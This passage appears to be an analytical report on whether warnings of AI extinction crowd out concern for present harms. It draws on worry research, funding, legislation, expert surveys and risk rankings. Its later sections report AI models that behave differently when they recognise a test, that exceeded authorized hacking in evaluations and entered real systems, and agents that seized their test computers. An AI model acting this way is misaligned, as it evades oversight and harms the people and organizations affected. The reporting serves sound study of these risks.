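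Study 3 wasn't an exact repeat of Study 2, however. Half the participants in Study 2 were British, while everyone in Study 3 was American. Participants in Study 2 also rated only one statement about each kind of outcome, whereas those in Study 3 rated all of them. A small effect could exist in Britain, or when people rate only one statement of each kind.

Oddly, people also rated the impact of present harms and of a catastrophe about equally, though they thought present harms were much more likely. A ten-point scale may be too short to show the difference, since someone who rates the impact of biased decisions at 8 can rate a catastrophe only two points higher.

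So reading a few headlines about extinction doesn't seem to make people care less about bias, at least in the short term. This is only weak evidence about budgets or legislation, because people can rate every danger highly in a survey, while a committee with time for one more hearing has to choose a topic. The extinction headlines in the experiment also didn't displace other news, since the comparison group read no headlines. In a newspaper, an extinction story might replace one about a wrongful arrest. And by 2024 the participants had already been exposed to a year of extinction warnings, so any lasting effect of those warnings would have been present in every group.

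### The finite pool of worry

Many versions of the distraction charge resemble the finite pool of worry, an older hypothesis that people can worry only so much, so that a new worry displaces an old one. The psychologist Elke Weber proposed it in the 1990s to explain why concern about the environment rises and falls. Early studies gave it some support. After the 2008 financial crisis, people in Britain and the United States seemed to become less concerned about climate change. *Beyond the finite pool of worry* (Błaszczyk and Dyczek, 2025) also cites a study of Argentine farmers in which greater concern about the climate went with less concern about politics.

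The pandemic was a much harsher test, because a frightening new danger reached almost everyone within weeks. Evensen, Whitmarsh and colleagues (2021), in *Effect of “finite pool of worry” and COVID-19 on UK climate change*, questioned the same 1,858 people in the United Kingdom in April 2019 and again in June 2020, after three months of lockdown. Answers to three of four questions about how serious climate change was didn't change significantly. On the fourth, about the danger to "you and your family", the average fell by 0.10 on a five-point scale. People became very slightly more convinced that climate change was real and caused by humans. Asked which was the bigger threat to the world's future, 55% chose climate change and 33% the coronavirus.

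A third of the original sample had dropped out by the second survey. The 14 months between the surveys also included school strikes over the climate and huge wildfires in Australia, which might have raised concern while the virus lowered it. Evensen and colleagues doubt this, partly because people who had heard of those events hadn't changed their views about the seriousness of climate change any more than people who hadn't heard of them.

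*Examining evidence for the Finite Pool of Worry* (Sisco, Constantino and colleagues, 2023) reached a similar conclusion in the United States, Italy and China. As people worried more about the virus, their worry about climate change did not fall. Weber, one of the researchers, helped produce some of the best evidence against her own hypothesis. An early poster from the project, *A Finite Pool of Worry or a Finite Pool of Attention?* (Sisco, Constantino and colleagues, 2020), reports that people who became more worried about the virus tended to become more worried about climate change too.

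War is a strong test of whether concern for one risk reduces concern for another. In autumn 2023 Błaszczyk and Dyczek analysed a telephone survey of 2,014 Ukrainians, just over half of whom said the war had changed their lives completely. About 56% of this group were highly concerned about suffering bad weather linked to climate change, compared with 44% of people whom the war had affected relatively little. After adjustment for age, gender and region, the most affected group had 2.35 times the odds of high rather than low concern.

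This doesn't show that the war raised anyone's concern, because the survey took place only once and some people worry more than others about everything. Ogunbode, Player and colleagues (2025), in *Climate Anxiety in Perspective*, cite a study in which young Britons who often worried about the climate also worried more often about the economy, politics and their relationships. Such people in Ukraine would score high on both questions. The poster by Sisco and colleagues is more persuasive because it compares people's answers with their own earlier ones.

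Other studies do support the hypothesis. Błaszczyk and Dyczek mention a small fall in climate concern in Norway during the pandemic. *Cross-crisis effects of COVID-19 on air pollution risk perception and mental stress* (Liu, Bi and colleagues, 2026) reports that residents of Nanjing, China, thought air pollution less dangerous in 2022 than in 2018–19. The air had become cleaner, but people's estimated exposure to pollution didn't predict how dangerous they thought it was, so Liu and colleagues suspect that worry about the virus had reduced worry about pollution. However, the two surveys questioned different people, the first face to face and the second online, and opinions can change for many reasons in three years.

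Experiments have also produced conflicting results. Błaszczyk and Dyczek describe one by Genschel and colleagues in which Europeans supported climate policies less after a message that mentioned the coronavirus or Russian aggression than after one about the climate alone. In an experiment by Rinscheid and Koos, the war in Ukraine did not reduce Germans' willingness to support climate action.

On balance, a new danger seems to reduce worry about climate change by little or nothing. Evensen and colleagues suggest that climate change has become a "permanent member" of many people's pool of worry over a decade or so. Far fewer people have worried about biased algorithms for that long, so concern about them may be easier to dislodge. The experiments by Hoes and Gilardi are reassuring on this point, but they tested a handful of headlines rather than years of news coverage.

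### Attention is scarcer than worry

Climate concern held steady in Britain, but the share of tweets mentioning the climate fell by more than half. Evensen and colleagues searched about 124 million tweets from the United Kingdom. In the year before March 2020, 0.145% of them contained the word "climate". From March to August 2020, 0.064% did, while about 1.5% contained "covid".

If the pandemic had displaced every other subject equally, climate's share of tweets would have fallen by about 1.5%, but it fell by 56%. Many tweets about the pandemic didn't contain the word "covid", but even if the pandemic had taken up a fifth of all tweets, an equal effect on every other subject would have cut climate's share by only a fifth, to 0.116%. Either the pandemic displaced other serious news more than it displaced other subjects, or there was less to say about the climate once lockdowns had stopped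 the marches.

Sisco and colleagues found the same split between worry and attention. Their poster draws on 17.6 million tweets and 82,000 news articles. As attention to the virus rose, attention to climate change and terrorism fell, but attention to unemployment and the economy increased, probably because discussions of lockdowns often mention jobs.

Zhu (1992), in *Issue Competition and Attention Distraction*, compared American polls from June 1990 to April 1991 with the number of stories on the New York Times front page and the evening television news. Both had limited space; a network newscast, for example, ran for about 22 minutes and held 12 to 15 stories. News about the federal budget deficit drew public concern away from the Gulf conflict, and vice versa. But both kinds of news increased concern about the recession, probably because reporters kept speculating about the effect on the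 economy.

For AI, then, much depends on whether extinction and discrimination are related as the virus and unemployment were. They may be, since reporters covering extinction warnings in 2023 often quoted critics such as Meredith Whittaker, who talked about present harms. But two topics can belong to the same story and still compete. After the ferry *Sewol* sank off South Korea in 2014, people blamed both the government and the ferry's owner. In *Redirecting the Focus of the Agenda*, Jang found that attention to one displaced attention to the other in online news, blogs and tweets. This resembles DAIR's complaint about blaming machines instead of companies. An article could discuss biased algorithms at length and still draw attention away from the companies behind them.

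Over longer periods, competition between issues seems to be the norm. Peng and Zhu (2024), in *Competition, Cooperation, and Coexistence*, analysed Gallup polls from 1958 to 2020 in which Americans named the country's most important problem. Issues mostly gained at each other's expense, though some rose together. The question encourages this result, because a person who names inflation isn't naming crime. The World Risk Poll has the same limitation, since respondents name the single greatest threat in their daily lives. Liu and colleagues report that the share naming pollution fell from 0.62% in 2019 to 0.38% in 2021, while the share naming health rose, but a person could switch from pollution to health without worrying any less about pollution. But even when people may list as many problems as they like, Zhu notes, they usually stop at four or five.

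Extinction warnings may have held less public attention than their critics feared. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, report that Google searches for "AI extinction" stayed very low even after the extinction statement of 2023. Searches for "AI regulation" were close to zero until late August 2025, when newspapers were reporting on suicides linked to chatbots. The researchers also tested campaign messages on 1,063 people. Messages about existential risk did worst in every demographic group, and messages about jobs and children did best. Some of the researchers work for a foundation that wants the public to demand action on AI, and they say they were moved by extinction warnings themselves, so they are unlikely to have hoped for this result. They now recommend campaigning on everyday harms to win rules that would also reduce catastrophic risk.

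If the public barely noticed the extinction warnings, they can't have taken much public attention from discrimination. Legislators and foundations, who control funding, noticed the warnings much more.

### From news coverage to money

A loss of attention can badly harm people even if nobody cares about them any less. In *News Droughts, News Floods, and U.S. Disaster Relief*, Eisensee and Strömberg studied how the American government responded to about 5,000 natural disasters between 1968 and 2002. The government was less likely to send relief when a disaster happened during the Olympic Games or other big news. The Olympics don't affect how badly disaster victims need help, so the likely explanation is that the Games reduced news coverage of the disasters and officials responded to that coverage.

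This is the best evidence for the mechanism behind the distraction charge, and it shows why steady levels of worry aren't very reassuring. But it concerns quick decisions about distant emergencies. A legislature usually considers a law on biased hiring software for months or years, and lobbyists on both sides keep reminding legislators of the issue, so two busy weeks of news should matter less.

Private donors also have limited money. Using records from the American Red Cross and the Federal Election Commission, Yildirim, Simonov and colleagues (2020) found in *Are Political and Charitable Giving Substitutes?* that Americans gave less to politics after natural disasters abroad. In a laboratory experiment, information about the importance of charity increased donations to charities and reduced donations to politicians, and information about political campaigns did the reverse. A donor who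 becomes frightened of AI will probably also give less to something else. But the money could come from a senator's campaign or a food bank, and the distraction charge is right only if it comes from work on present harms.

### What Grunewald found in 2023

In late 2023, Erich Grunewald looked for signs that concern about present harms had fallen since that spring's extinction warnings. He worked in AI governance and said he was closer to the safety camp than the ethics camp.

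Grunewald first looked at Google searches and found that those for "algorithmic bias" and "AI ethics" had risen since the spring. He then estimated how searches about existential risk affected other searches, after allowing for general interest in AI. An increase of one standard deviation in existential risk searches went with a fall of 0.3 standard deviations in searches for "copyright" and a rise of 0.3 in searches for the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI. Most of the other effects were too small to distinguish from zero. Grunewald admitted that this was weak evidence, because his method assumed that nothing else was driving both kinds of search. People also search for "copyright" for many reasons unrelated to AI.

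On Twitter, critics of the extinction warnings gained followers faster than before, with sudden jumps for Whittaker, Emily Bender and Arvind Narayanan. These three were among the best-known critics, so some of the new followers probably followed them because of the dispute over extinction. In their case, the warnings seem to have brought attention to people who work on present harms.

Grunewald also found no sign that work on present harms was short of funding. In 2023 the Ford and MacArthur foundations made large grants to organizations that do this work, including DAIR and the Algorithmic Justice League. That November, ten American philanthropies promised more than $200 million for such work. But he pointed out that foundations can take months to decide on a grant, so it was too early to see a slow change in priorities.

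The policy record was mixed. President Biden's order on AI that October dealt with bias, fraud, privacy and lost jobs as well as catastrophic risks. At the British government's AI Safety Summit a few days later, three of the four discussions about risks concerned extreme dangers, and one covered democracy, fairness and human rights. Grunewald considered the summit only weak evidence of crowding out, because the organizers had explained that other international bodies and national governments were already dealing with bias.

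His review covers only a few months, and it can't show how much support work on present harms would have received without the warnings. But it does make the worst version of the charge hard to believe, because the best-known ethics organizations had no trouble raising money in 2023, even as others were warning of extinction.

### Money and laws since 2025

Some later funding decisions also count against the charge. In October 2025 ten American foundations, including MacArthur and Ford, announced Humanity AI, a programme to spend $500 million over five years on AI's effects on work, education, culture and democracy.

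A British decision is better evidence for the critics. In February 2025 the government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and announced that the institute would focus on more severe risks and not on bias, a present harm. The critics had predicted this kind of choice, but it doesn't prove that talk of extinction was the reason, since the government was emphasizing crime and national security.

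American states have produced the fullest record of new laws. They enacted 159 AI laws in 2025 and 109 more by 1 July 2026, according to Babwah Brennen (2026), in *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026*. In 2026 the most common subject was companion chatbots, which imitate a friend or partner. Fourteen new laws regulated them, mostly by requiring warnings that the chatbot isn't human and safeguards against self-harm and sexual content involving minors. At least six more restricted how health insurers use AI. The Transparency Coalition's *84 New State AI Laws Signal Growing Momentum for Child Safety* (2026) gives a lower total for almost the same period, so the total depends on the definition of an AI law. The coalition campaigns for such laws, and most of those it highlights also concern present harms.

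Laws about catastrophic risk are much rarer. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, covers those in California, New York and Illinois. These laws deal with safety plans, transparency and the reporting of serious incidents at companies that build the most powerful models. Illinois also requires independent audits, according to *CCIA Report Illustrates Expanding State Artificial Intelligence Regulation This Year* (Jones, 2026), written on behalf of a technology trade association.

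The states that regulate the most powerful models have also addressed other risks. California's law on those models took effect on 1 January 2026, the same day as its law on companion chatbots, according to National Law Review's *U.S. AI Law* (2026). Jones reports that California later enacted several more bills on chatbots and on digital copies of real people.

Discrimination by algorithms is the present harm that Kate Crawford and many later critics cared about most, but Babwah Brennen describes a "near total collapse" in 2026 of broad protection against it. Colorado had passed the first such law in 2024, covering many kinds of important decisions, but its legislators replaced it with a much narrower one. This loss doesn't show up in a count of laws on "present harms", because a new rule about chatbots offsets the loss of a broad discrimination law.

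But Colorado's original law doesn't appear to have failed because of extinction warnings. When the governor signed it, he said he feared it would hamper innovation. In December 2025 President Trump ordered federal officials to challenge state AI laws they considered too burdensome, and he criticized Colorado's by name in the order. The order left room for laws on child safety and data centres, and Babwah Brennen thinks this helped steer states towards those subjects. If another AI issue drew lawmakers' attention away from discrimination, it was most likely children's use of chatbots, which is also a present harm.

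The collapse was also only partial. National Law Review's *AI Legislation* (2026) describes new state laws on AI in hiring and employment that require audits and make employers responsible for preventing discrimination. These laws are narrower than Colorado's first law, but they cover some of the decisions that matter most to people.

Congress could create a conflict between the two concerns in the future. Mondaq's *Congress And State Lawmakers Are Racing To Keep Up With AI* (2026) describes a June 2026 draft bill that would set national rules for the most powerful models and, for three years, override certain state laws on how companies develop AI. The draft would leave much state legislation in place. A version that also overrode state laws on discrimination would actually trade protection against present harms for protection against catastrophe.

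## Whether the pandemic is a fair comparison for AI

Many people who fear an AI catastrophe see early 2020 as a preview of how governments would respond to warnings of one. Victoria Krakovna, an AI safety researcher, made the comparison in a 2020 post about "slow takeoff", a future in which AI transforms the economy over years rather than days or weeks. Under the definition she used, world output would double over a four-year period before it first doubled within a single year. Krakovna argued that most institutions had wasted the opportunities the pandemic gave them to learn from smaller accidents, act on warning signs and agree that there was a problem. Slow takeoff sounds reassuring because it seems to offer the same opportunities.

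Governments had learned from SARS, but they didn't adapt those lessons to a virus that people could spread without symptoms. Western countries had at least a month's warning while the virus spread in China, but most of them didn't use it to stock up on protective equipment or build up testing. Agreement that the virus was a serious danger came late, and some people were still calling it "overblown" in March. Until then, people who wanted to act seemed to be panicking, while those who dismissed the danger seemed prudent. Krakovna expected the same delay in agreeing on the danger of AI, possibly a much longer one, because people can dismiss each new advance as not real AI.

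The pandemic was arguably easier to prepare for. There had been flu pandemics within living memory, and Bill Gates and many infectious disease specialists had spent years warning of another. Few people thought the idea absurd, and masks are cheap. If governments wouldn't buy enough masks against a danger they already accepted, they seem unlikely to prepare better for a danger from AI that many people regard as science fiction.

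AI might be easier to handle in other ways. AI companies can decide not to release a dangerous system, whereas health ministers can't decide whether a new virus will appear. Most governments took about two months to act on the coronavirus, which was too slow for a virus but would be quick enough for a danger that took years to develop. Krakovna replied that the years before 2020 are the better comparison for slow takeoff, and that governments had let their preparations lapse in those years too. She later took some hope from the response to the Omicron variant, which she thought was generally faster than the response to the original virus, though by then governments had two years of experience with the same disease.

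### Base rates and mechanisms

Flu pandemics began in 1918, 1957, 1968 and 2009, or roughly one every 25 years. A health minister could therefore put the chance of a new one in any given year at about 4%, even with no sign of an outbreak. Nobody can estimate the chance of an AI catastrophe this way, because one has never happened. *There's Little Evidence for Today's AI Alarmism*, the think tank ITIF's response to the 2023 statement on extinction risk from AI, called the horrors of viruses and atomic bombs "all too real" and many AI risks "vague and speculative".

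This objection defeats any argument that AI catastrophe is likely because the pandemic happened, but Krakovna was asking how institutions respond to warnings. A government that neglects a danger with a good historical record may well neglect one without such a record. The missing record also doesn't make AI catastrophe improbable, and people have to estimate its probability from other evidence, such as how existing AI systems behave.

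Doctors also understood how respiratory infections spread and kill, so they could be fairly sure that tests and hospital supplies would help against the virus. For AI to take control from people, a system would have to acquire aims its developers didn't intend, conceal them, gain enough resources and defeat attempts to stop it, and any of these steps might fail. Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid* urges readers to examine how disaster could actually happen, and expects new risks to turn out more like old ones than either side admits. It says there is little evidence that AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) act of their own volition, but that software can do terrible damage without being autonomous.

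This is a good reason to distrust an expensive precaution designed for one imagined route, but a poor one for not testing and monitoring AI systems, since that is how researchers would discover a mechanism. People also knew less about the virus than it seems in hindsight. Health agencies took a long time to accept how much it spread through the air, and many offices kept disinfecting surfaces long after there was good evidence that this did little.

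### A comparison chosen after the fact

People can defend a warning by citing the pandemic, or dismiss one by citing a scare that came to nothing. In *AI and Rumors of Impending Doom*, James Lewis of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, calls AI the latest in a series of panics that all proved wrong. His examples include a 1964 prediction of an age of famine, fears in the early 1970s that the planet couldn't sustain 4 billion people, and peak oil.

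One of Lewis's examples supports the other side. In 2019 a pundit predicted that the next pandemic would kill tens of millions of people in a short time. Lewis counts this as a failed prediction because COVID-19 killed 7 million in three years. But that counts only officially reported deaths, and the WHO has estimated about 15 million excess deaths in 2020 and 2021 alone. Someone who took the pundit seriously in 2019 and bought masks would have benefited greatly.

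Lewis is right that one correct warning doesn't make warnings reliable. But his own list is selective too, because he chose most of its entries for having failed. He leaves out successful warnings, such as those about the ozone layer, and he accepts that nuclear war was a real existential threat. We can't use the pandemic, his list of failed prophecies, or Hansen and Tickner's collection of supposed overreactions to estimate how often warnings like those about AI come true.

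### AI is useful, and the people who warn about it build it

ITIF calls the pandemic analogy flawed because nobody wanted the coronavirus, whereas hundreds of millions of people use AI. It prefers a comparison with climate change, because fossil fuels have also brought large benefits along with harms that build up gradually. It recommends patience, and takes from the pandemic the lesson that governments make bad decisions when they act quickly and under pressure.

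The more useful AI is, the more people lose if its development is halted, and the more likely a disaster has to be before halting it is worthwhile. Testing a model before release sacrifices much less of that usefulness. The contrast with the pandemic is also smaller than it looks, because people in 2020 gave up school, travel and company, all of which they valued. Governments rushed decisions in March 2020 partly because they had prepared so little in January and February. Climate change isn't an encouraging model either, since emissions kept rising through decades of warnings.

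The epidemiologists who raised the alarm in 2020 had no commercial interest in the virus, but some of the loudest warnings about AI come from companies racing to build it. This makes people wonder whether those companies believe what they say. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, answered this in October 2026 in a reply that Zvi Mowshowitz reproduces in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*. He said that a company can raise standards across the industry by showing how to build AI responsibly, and that it has far more influence if its products are among the best. As evidence of sincerity, he listed decisions that had cost Anthropic money, such as withholding its most capable models from general release between February and June 2026 while it improved their safeguards.

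That is a coherent reason for someone who is frightened of AI to build it, but a company that simply wanted to build AI would say the same thing. Warnings from people who leave, as Geoffrey Hinton left Google, are easier to trust. David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, resigned in October 2026 and said that the companies "aren't being nearly careful enough". But Mowshowitz writes in *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken* that Robinson isn't especially worried about existential risk. His resignation is evidence that a leading company is careless, which matters for many kinds of harm, but it shouldn't be counted as another warning about extinction.

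### Whether LessWrong recognized the pandemic early

Many users of LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning, were worrying about AI long before most people had heard of it, and users of the forum have congratulated themselves on seeing the pandemic coming. Some people argue that if they were right about the virus when the authorities were wrong, perhaps they deserve a hearing on AI.

On 4 February 2020, a friend asked the computer scientist Scott Aaronson how worried to be about COVID-19. He replied within two minutes that ordinary flu was a much greater risk. By the end of March, both of her parents had the disease. In *On "armchair epidemiology"*, dated 30 March, Aaronson wished he had listened to "contrarian, rationalist nerds and tech tycoons", including the economist Robin Hanson, Bill Gates and the LessWrong founder Eliezer Yudkowsky.

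A critic later checked the forum's archive and called the story of its foresight a myth. Some North American shops had sold out of masks in January, before the forum's first post on the virus. That post was cautious and recommended vitamins. The next came on 5 February, three days after the New York Times reported that experts thought a pandemic likely. Forum members didn't sound seriously worried in their posts until the second half of the month.

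| Date (2020) | On LessWrong | Elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Late January | First post, by a self-described prepper | 37% of Americans tell pollsters they are very concerned |
| 25 February | Users discuss when to cancel a workshop, and the top answer follows official guidance | The CDC warns of severe disruption, and San Francisco declares an emergency |
| 26 February | | Canada's health minister advises people to store food and medicine |
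| 28 February | The most prominent post telling readers to prepare | US share prices have been falling sharply for a week |
| Early March | The number of posts explodes | Shoppers empty shelves in several American and Canadian cities |

The forum's defenders have some evidence too. Dominic Cummings, then the British prime minister's chief adviser, said writers from this community had convinced him that the government had to change its policy. Gregory Lewis, a researcher on biological risks, said in April 2020 that many people in effective altruism, a movement that overlaps with LessWrong, had been "comfortably ahead of the curve" compared with most non-experts. But in the same interview he complained about the "obnoxious stupidity" of much of their discussion, and said some of them had criticized British policy without understanding the questions behind it.

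The critic is right about the forum. Cummings's story shows that its writers had an influential reader, but it doesn't show that they were early. Individual users may have privately recognized the danger earlier than their posts suggest, but so may the people who bought those masks. Still, a LessWrong reader at the end of February got much better advice than someone who listened to Fauci, who was saying nobody needed to change their habits yet.

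Even being early would have been weak evidence of good judgment. If 37% of Americans were very concerned in late January, a person with perfect judgment would have been at most 2.7 times (1 divided by 0.37) as likely as the average American to be very concerned. Publicly telling people to prepare in January would have been rarer, and so stronger evidence. In the comments on Aaronson's post, David Karger asked how many of the people whom the mainstream considers unreliable had been wrong about the virus, since somebody's random guess will always turn out right. Aaronson didn't say how many, but answered that those who were right still deserve more trust, especially if their reasons and recommendations were also right, and left readers to decide how much more. Noticing that reported cases double every few days is also a different skill from judging what a future AI system would do.

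### What AI experts believe

In January 2020 few doctors said how likely they thought a pandemic was. AI researchers have given many estimates of the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI, and these vary widely. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) contrasts the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, who put the chance at 99%, with Yann LeCun, a pioneer of the field, who thinks it is effectively zero.

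Field surveyed 111 people with experience in AI research or engineering and found that 77% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, while 43% agreed that such risks are generally overstated. If the same people answered both questions, at least a fifth agreed with both statements. The two views are compatible, since someone can think that a danger deserves research and that the headlines exaggerate it. Opinion was also divided on whether people could always turn off an AI system that behaved badly (35% agreed) and on whether advanced systems would develop a drive to preserve themselves (51% agreed).

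The main argument for the danger is instrumental convergence, the idea that almost any goal gives a system reason to gather resources and avoid being switched off. Field reports that 63% of respondents had never heard of it or had only heard the name. The least worried respondents knew the least about such concepts. Learning the arguments may make people worry, or people who already worry may be more likely to read them. Only about one in ten of the 1,090 people Field emailed replied, and most of the safety researchers in the sample came from a fellowship programme he belonged to, so the percentages are a rough guide at best.

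Experts have since revised their views in both directions. David Dalrymple, a programme director at a British government research agency, cut his estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction from 40–50% to 5–8% in January 2026, according to Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved*. The article explains that one reason for such optimism is that language models pick up a good understanding of human values from human writing, whereas researchers once feared they could never teach a machine those values. Companies have also improved their systems in small steps, which gives them chances to correct mistakes.

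In November 2026 Christiano (2026), in *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, put the chance of an AI takeover at roughly 50% if people build AI as fast and as easily as they can. Paul Christiano helped invent one of the main methods for training chatbots and until this year was head of safety at the US government's main AI agency. He also sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, though he was speaking only for himself. His estimate isn't directly comparable with Dalrymple's, because a takeover might leave people alive and Christiano was describing a world that takes few precautions. But even a 5% chance of disaster is far more than enough to justify a cheap and reasonably effective precaution.

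### El Louadi's missing preconditions

On 30 November 2025, El Louadi argued that an AI catastrophe would require AI that keeps improving itself, AI that has its own strategic awareness, and misalignment (a gap between what an AI system does and what people want from it) that is lethal and that nobody can fix. Sixty years after the statistician I. J. Good proposed that a machine might design ever better machines, El Louadi found no examples of any of these. He concluded that catastrophe was improbable in the near term and that governments should concentrate on harms they can observe.

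He was right that nobody had seen a machine improve itself without human direction, but two of his graphs are weaker evidence than they appear. One has a line labelled as the observed trend in AI performance, with no sudden bend. He calculated that line from the growth in computing power, using a formula that assumes performance improves smoothly, so it couldn't have shown a bend. The other shows yearly gains on MMLU, a popular exam for language models, shrinking from 16.1 points in 2021 to 3.6 in 2025 despite much higher spending, but gains on an exam have to shrink as scores approach 100%.

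Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* finds that, on several measures, AI began to improve faster around the time companies released the first "reasoning" models in 2024. These models work through a problem before they answer. The measures mostly cover programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers, and Epoch AI warns that other abilities may not have sped up as much.

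There is now also some evidence that AI is speeding up its own development. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data. According to Luisa Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* (RSI is recursive self-improvement), METR's best guess is that in October 2026 Anthropic was improving its AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR also estimated that AI was responsible for about 80% of the speed-up.

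Outsiders can't check most of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic removed more than half of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of that evidence could plausibly be interpreted in several ways. Working twice as fast also isn't a runaway process. If each improvement is twice as hard to find as the last, researchers who work twice as fast make progress at the same rate as before. AI still seems poor at some of the judgments that research needs. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

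Strategic awareness is harder to measure. In *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*, Kumari reports that Anthropic has found its models sometimes recognize that they are being tested and behave differently. This awareness is modest, but it makes good behaviour in a test weaker evidence of good behaviour elsewhere.

AI systems have also broken rules in ways that affected people outside a laboratory. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that when the UK AI Security Institute tested the hacking skills of Claude Mythos 5, the model went beyond what the testers had authorized in 9 of 43 runs, and its actions affected real people and organizations. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four other cases in which Claude models got into real computer systems without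 permission. The models had been told they were in a simulation, but somebody had connected it to the internet by mistake. Anthropic then searched about 481 million records of its models' activity and found nothing else as serious.

The figure of nine in 43 doesn't measure how often the model misbehaves in ordinary use, because the testers had asked it to hack and Anthropic had switched off its usual safeguards. These cases also don't show a desire for power. Christiano thinks another incident, in which AI agents that OpenAI was testing took control of the computers running the test, went almost the way an attempted takeover would. He says the main differences were that the agents didn't treat humans as obstacles and had no ambition to take over completely. But sceptics doubt that an AI system will ever see humans that way or have that ambition.

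El Louadi's claim about lethal misalignment is still consistent with the record, because no AI system has caused a catastrophe. He also wrote that ordinary engineering was making the worst failures much rarer each year. Later, in August 2026, Anthropic raised its rating of the risk from misalignment from "very low" to "low", according to *Mythos 5が「手段を選ばず」「人間を欺き」「競合排除」*, an article on the Japanese technology site ITmedia. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists limitations that include the possibility that models are hiding abilities, and that dangerous abilities or tendencies could change suddenly as models get larger.

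METR checked that rating. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed that the risk was low but questioned the report's methodology, according to Mowshowitz. They relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could have vetoed the review, although it removed nothing. In November, in *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR similarly judged that the catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed an early-warning line that Anthropic had set. Rodriguez describes that line as the point where AI lets the company make two years of progress in one.

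The risk may be low partly because AI can't yet do enough to cause a catastrophe, but that reason will weaken if AI keeps improving. METR measures progress by a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would take to do the tasks that the model completes half the time. According to Newsroom America, METR's original chart showed the time horizon doubling about every four months, or growing eightfold in a year. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) added tasks that take people far longer and found that some abilities were still improving exponentially.

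In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam replies that tests like METR's mostly use tasks that are much tidier than real work. Data from inside OpenAI and Google show AI completing much shorter tasks at those companies than the charts suggest, and he finds that the gap between forecasts and reality is widening. If he is right, AI will remain too limited to cause a catastrophe for longer than METR's trend implies. His data don't show whether AI would be safe once it was capable of causing one.

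## Choosing between near-term and long-term harms

Worrying about one danger rarely makes people worry less about another, but a foundation can't spend the same money twice, so it has to choose when work on present harms and work on catastrophe compete for a grant. The obvious approach is to find out which problem is bigger and fund that one.

### How 272 experts ranked the risks

In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) tried to compare the problems by size. They ran a Delphi study, a survey in which experts answer anonymously over several rounds and can revise their answers after seeing everyone else's. The 272 experts came from 37 countries, and 214 completed all three rounds, held in September, October and November 2025.

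The list of 24 risks included both discrimination and AI that pursues its own goals against people's wishes. For each risk they knew about, the experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, according to how likely each level was by September 2030. They did this once on the assumption that companies and governments would carry on as before, and once on the assumption that they would take practical, cost-effective precautions. These five risks had the highest average severity:

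| Risk | Average severity (1 to 5) | Chance of catastrophe by 2030 | Chance with practical precautions |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI with dangerous capabilities, such as deception or hacking | 3.49 | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% | 12% |
| Competition between developers or countries | 3.49 | 16.6% | 7% |
| Concentration of power | 3.47 | 18.0% | 11% |
| False or misleading information | 3.44 | 12.8% | 5–10% |

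Discrimination and AI pursuing its own goals are both missing from this top five. They are also missing from the top five when all the experts picked the three risks that concerned them most, where weapons and cyberattacks came first, chosen by 27% of the experts. But AI pursuing its own goals overlaps with dangerous capabilities, and the experts gave it about a 17% chance of causing a catastrophe. People argue most about discrimination and AI pursuing its own goals, but both ranked below weapons and the concentration of power.

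One expert's answer on discrimination shows how it differs from the top-ranked risks. The expert gave it a 70% chance of causing substantial harm and a 30% chance of causing severe harm, because companies and governments are rapidly adopting biased systems for hiring, credit, insurance and criminal justice. These estimates leave no chance that discrimination will do little harm or be catastrophic.

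"Catastrophic" also covered much more than extinction. It meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or something comparable, such as oppression on a global scale. American regulators typically value preventing one death at more than $10 million, and by that measure a million deaths would be over a hundred times as bad as a $100 billion loss. An expert who gave cyberattacks a 20% chance of catastrophe may have been thinking mostly of financial losses. Under this definition, the experts gave all 24 risks, including discrimination, at least a 5% chance of becoming catastrophic even with precautions. Saeri and colleagues add that experts who volunteer for such surveys may be unusually worried, and that specialists tend to give extreme outcomes higher odds than superforecasters do.

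They chose a five-year horizon because it was short enough for experts to rely on current trends and long enough for AI to change a great deal. This horizon leaves out every catastrophe after 2030, when people who expect slower progress would expect most of the danger. It also leaves out much of the damage from discrimination, since a family denied a mortgage by a biased program in 2029 may be poorer for decades. So the ranking can't settle whether near-term or long-term harms matter more, but it does show that many experts expect the severe risks to arise in the same few years as the familiar ones.

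### Why the smaller problem may deserve the next grant

A foundation couldn't decide what to fund from a ranking of risks by size alone, even a perfect one. Saeri and colleagues didn't ask which precautions would work or how much they would cost, and they warn that a moderate risk that is easy to fix may call for a different response from a catastrophic one that nobody can reduce.

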